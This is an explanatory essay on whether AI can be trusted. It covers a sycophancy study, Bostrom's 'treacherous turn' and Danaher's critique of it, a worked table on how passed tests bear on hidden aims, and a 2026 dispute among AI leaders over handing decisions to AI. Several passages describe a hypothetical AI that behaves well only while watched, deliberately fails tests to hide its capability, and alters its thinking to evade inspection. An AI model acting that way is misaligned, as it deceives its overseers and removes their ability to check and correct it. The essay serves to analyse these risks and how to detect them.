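The study provides limited evidence about sycophancy because it measured the AI's own bias on a decision rather than whether the AI agreed with the user, and all eight models are old. Xiao and Yu tested sycophancy more directly by having a user suggest a wrong answer. The suggestion reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy but not Claude Opus 5's, so developers may be able to reduce sycophancy.

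### Whether good behaviour can justify trust

People could try to find out an AI's aims by testing it in a controlled setting and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom objects that an AI with bad aims might realise that behaving well is the best way to get released, and so cooperate until it was strong enough that nobody could stop it. He calls this a treacherous turn. The AI might also deliberately fail some tests to hide how capable it had become.

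Danaher compares Bostrom's argument about AI to a debate about God. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying alone in a forest fire, and conclude that a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to tell whether such suffering is pointless, because it may be necessary for some good that only God understands. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer good aims from an AI's seemingly good conduct, because that conduct may serve a bad end that we can't see.

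Somebody who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree should obviously help. But anyone who accepts the theists' reply that any suffering may serve a hidden good seems to have no reason to think that helping is right. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn has a similar consequence, though only for our dealings with AI. If good behaviour can always hide a bad motive, no record of good behaviour can justify trust, and we cannot even rule out that an existing system is already pretending.

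He draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. The first is that Bostrom's idea leads to absurd suspicion and needs revising. People rely on past experience with machines all the time, and refusing to do so resembles David Hume's doubt that past sunrises can prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The second is that Bostrom is right and should be much more worried than he is, in which case people should stop developing AI altogether. Even years of apparent benefits wouldn't show that an AI was safe, since helping people might be part of a longer plan.

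The comparison with Hume seems weak, because an AI that wanted to be released would have something to gain by behaving well only while people are watching, and the sun has nothing to gain by rising only then. Danaher notes that the comparison with God also breaks down, in a way that makes AI harder to trust. If God made everything, then everything is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas a few tests in an artificial setting reveal much less about an AI.

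Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, objected that we could be fairly confident no existing system had made a treacherous turn, because we know a lot about how such systems work. In a summary of the paper for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Danaher conceded that he had pushed the point too far, but he still thought people would not know what to look for when a system did make such a turn. He may have conceded too much, because the exchange predates modern language models, whose developers understand their inner workings much less well than Sotala assumed.

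Another reply is that a record can be good evidence without being proof. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI has hidden aims. An AI with good aims would pass all of ten tests. How much ten passes should reassure you depends on how often an AI with hidden aims would give itself away:

| Chance that hidden aims show in one test | Chance of hidden aims after ten passes |
|---|---|
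| 20% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

The last row is Danaher's case, and it holds only if the deception is perfect. The table also assumes that the AI's slips are unrelated. An AI that understood the tests well enough to avoid one slip might avoid all of them, and then ten tests would provide little more evidence than one. So good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as an AI gets better at predicting its overseers, and that same ability would make it a good judge of human error.

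Tests that the AI can't recognise as tests, and inspection of its internal workings, could restore some of that evidence. Bostrom doubts that inspection would be enough, because an AI that suspected surveillance might adjust its thinking.

### Believing an adviser and giving it power

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly argued about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand over authority in many cases. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to driving, saying people should drive much less if statistics show that driverless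 cars are safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".

Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Critics told Axios that handing over some decisions could gradually lead to handing over all of them.

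Amodei replied on 25 November that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should refuse to give up self-determination even if the promise were true. He thought the same applied to government by AI. He called his view mixed on the separate question of letting an AI do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wrote that automation could save many lives, but that AI that builds its own successors might need limits, and that people might want to keep some activities for themselves.

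Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). In his reply, Amodei did not mention the February remark about life-critical cases, although he could have said that those were tasks, not government. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much. Altman's stated views resemble Amodei's, and Castro suggests the disagreement may be smaller in practice than it sounds.

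The dispute is easier to follow if we separate believing an adviser from giving it power. To believe an AI, people need reason to think it is accurate and honest about the question. To give it power over a decision, they also need reason to think it will act well when nobody is checking, and some way to take the power back. A passenger can hand control to a driverless car without believing anything it says, because crashes are easy to count. A city council could believe an AI's forecast of what a tax would do and still vote on the tax itself, because the forecast doesn't determine who ought to pay.

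Supporters of handing decisions to AI have the stronger case where people agree on the goal and can measure the results. Keeping a human in charge can make results worse there, as it did with most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm. Critics have the stronger case where people disagree about the goal or a mistake can't be undone. Amodei's argument against autocracy would apply even to a ruler who was always right about the facts, so greater accuracy can't answer it.

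The separation can also fail without anyone deciding to end it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding the systems that run finance and politics. A hospital board, for example, might keep the right to approve every new booking system but read only summaries written by the AI that built it. The board would still vote, but the AI would determine what its members believed. They would have more control over the decision if their own engineers picked a random sample of the trial runs before each vote.
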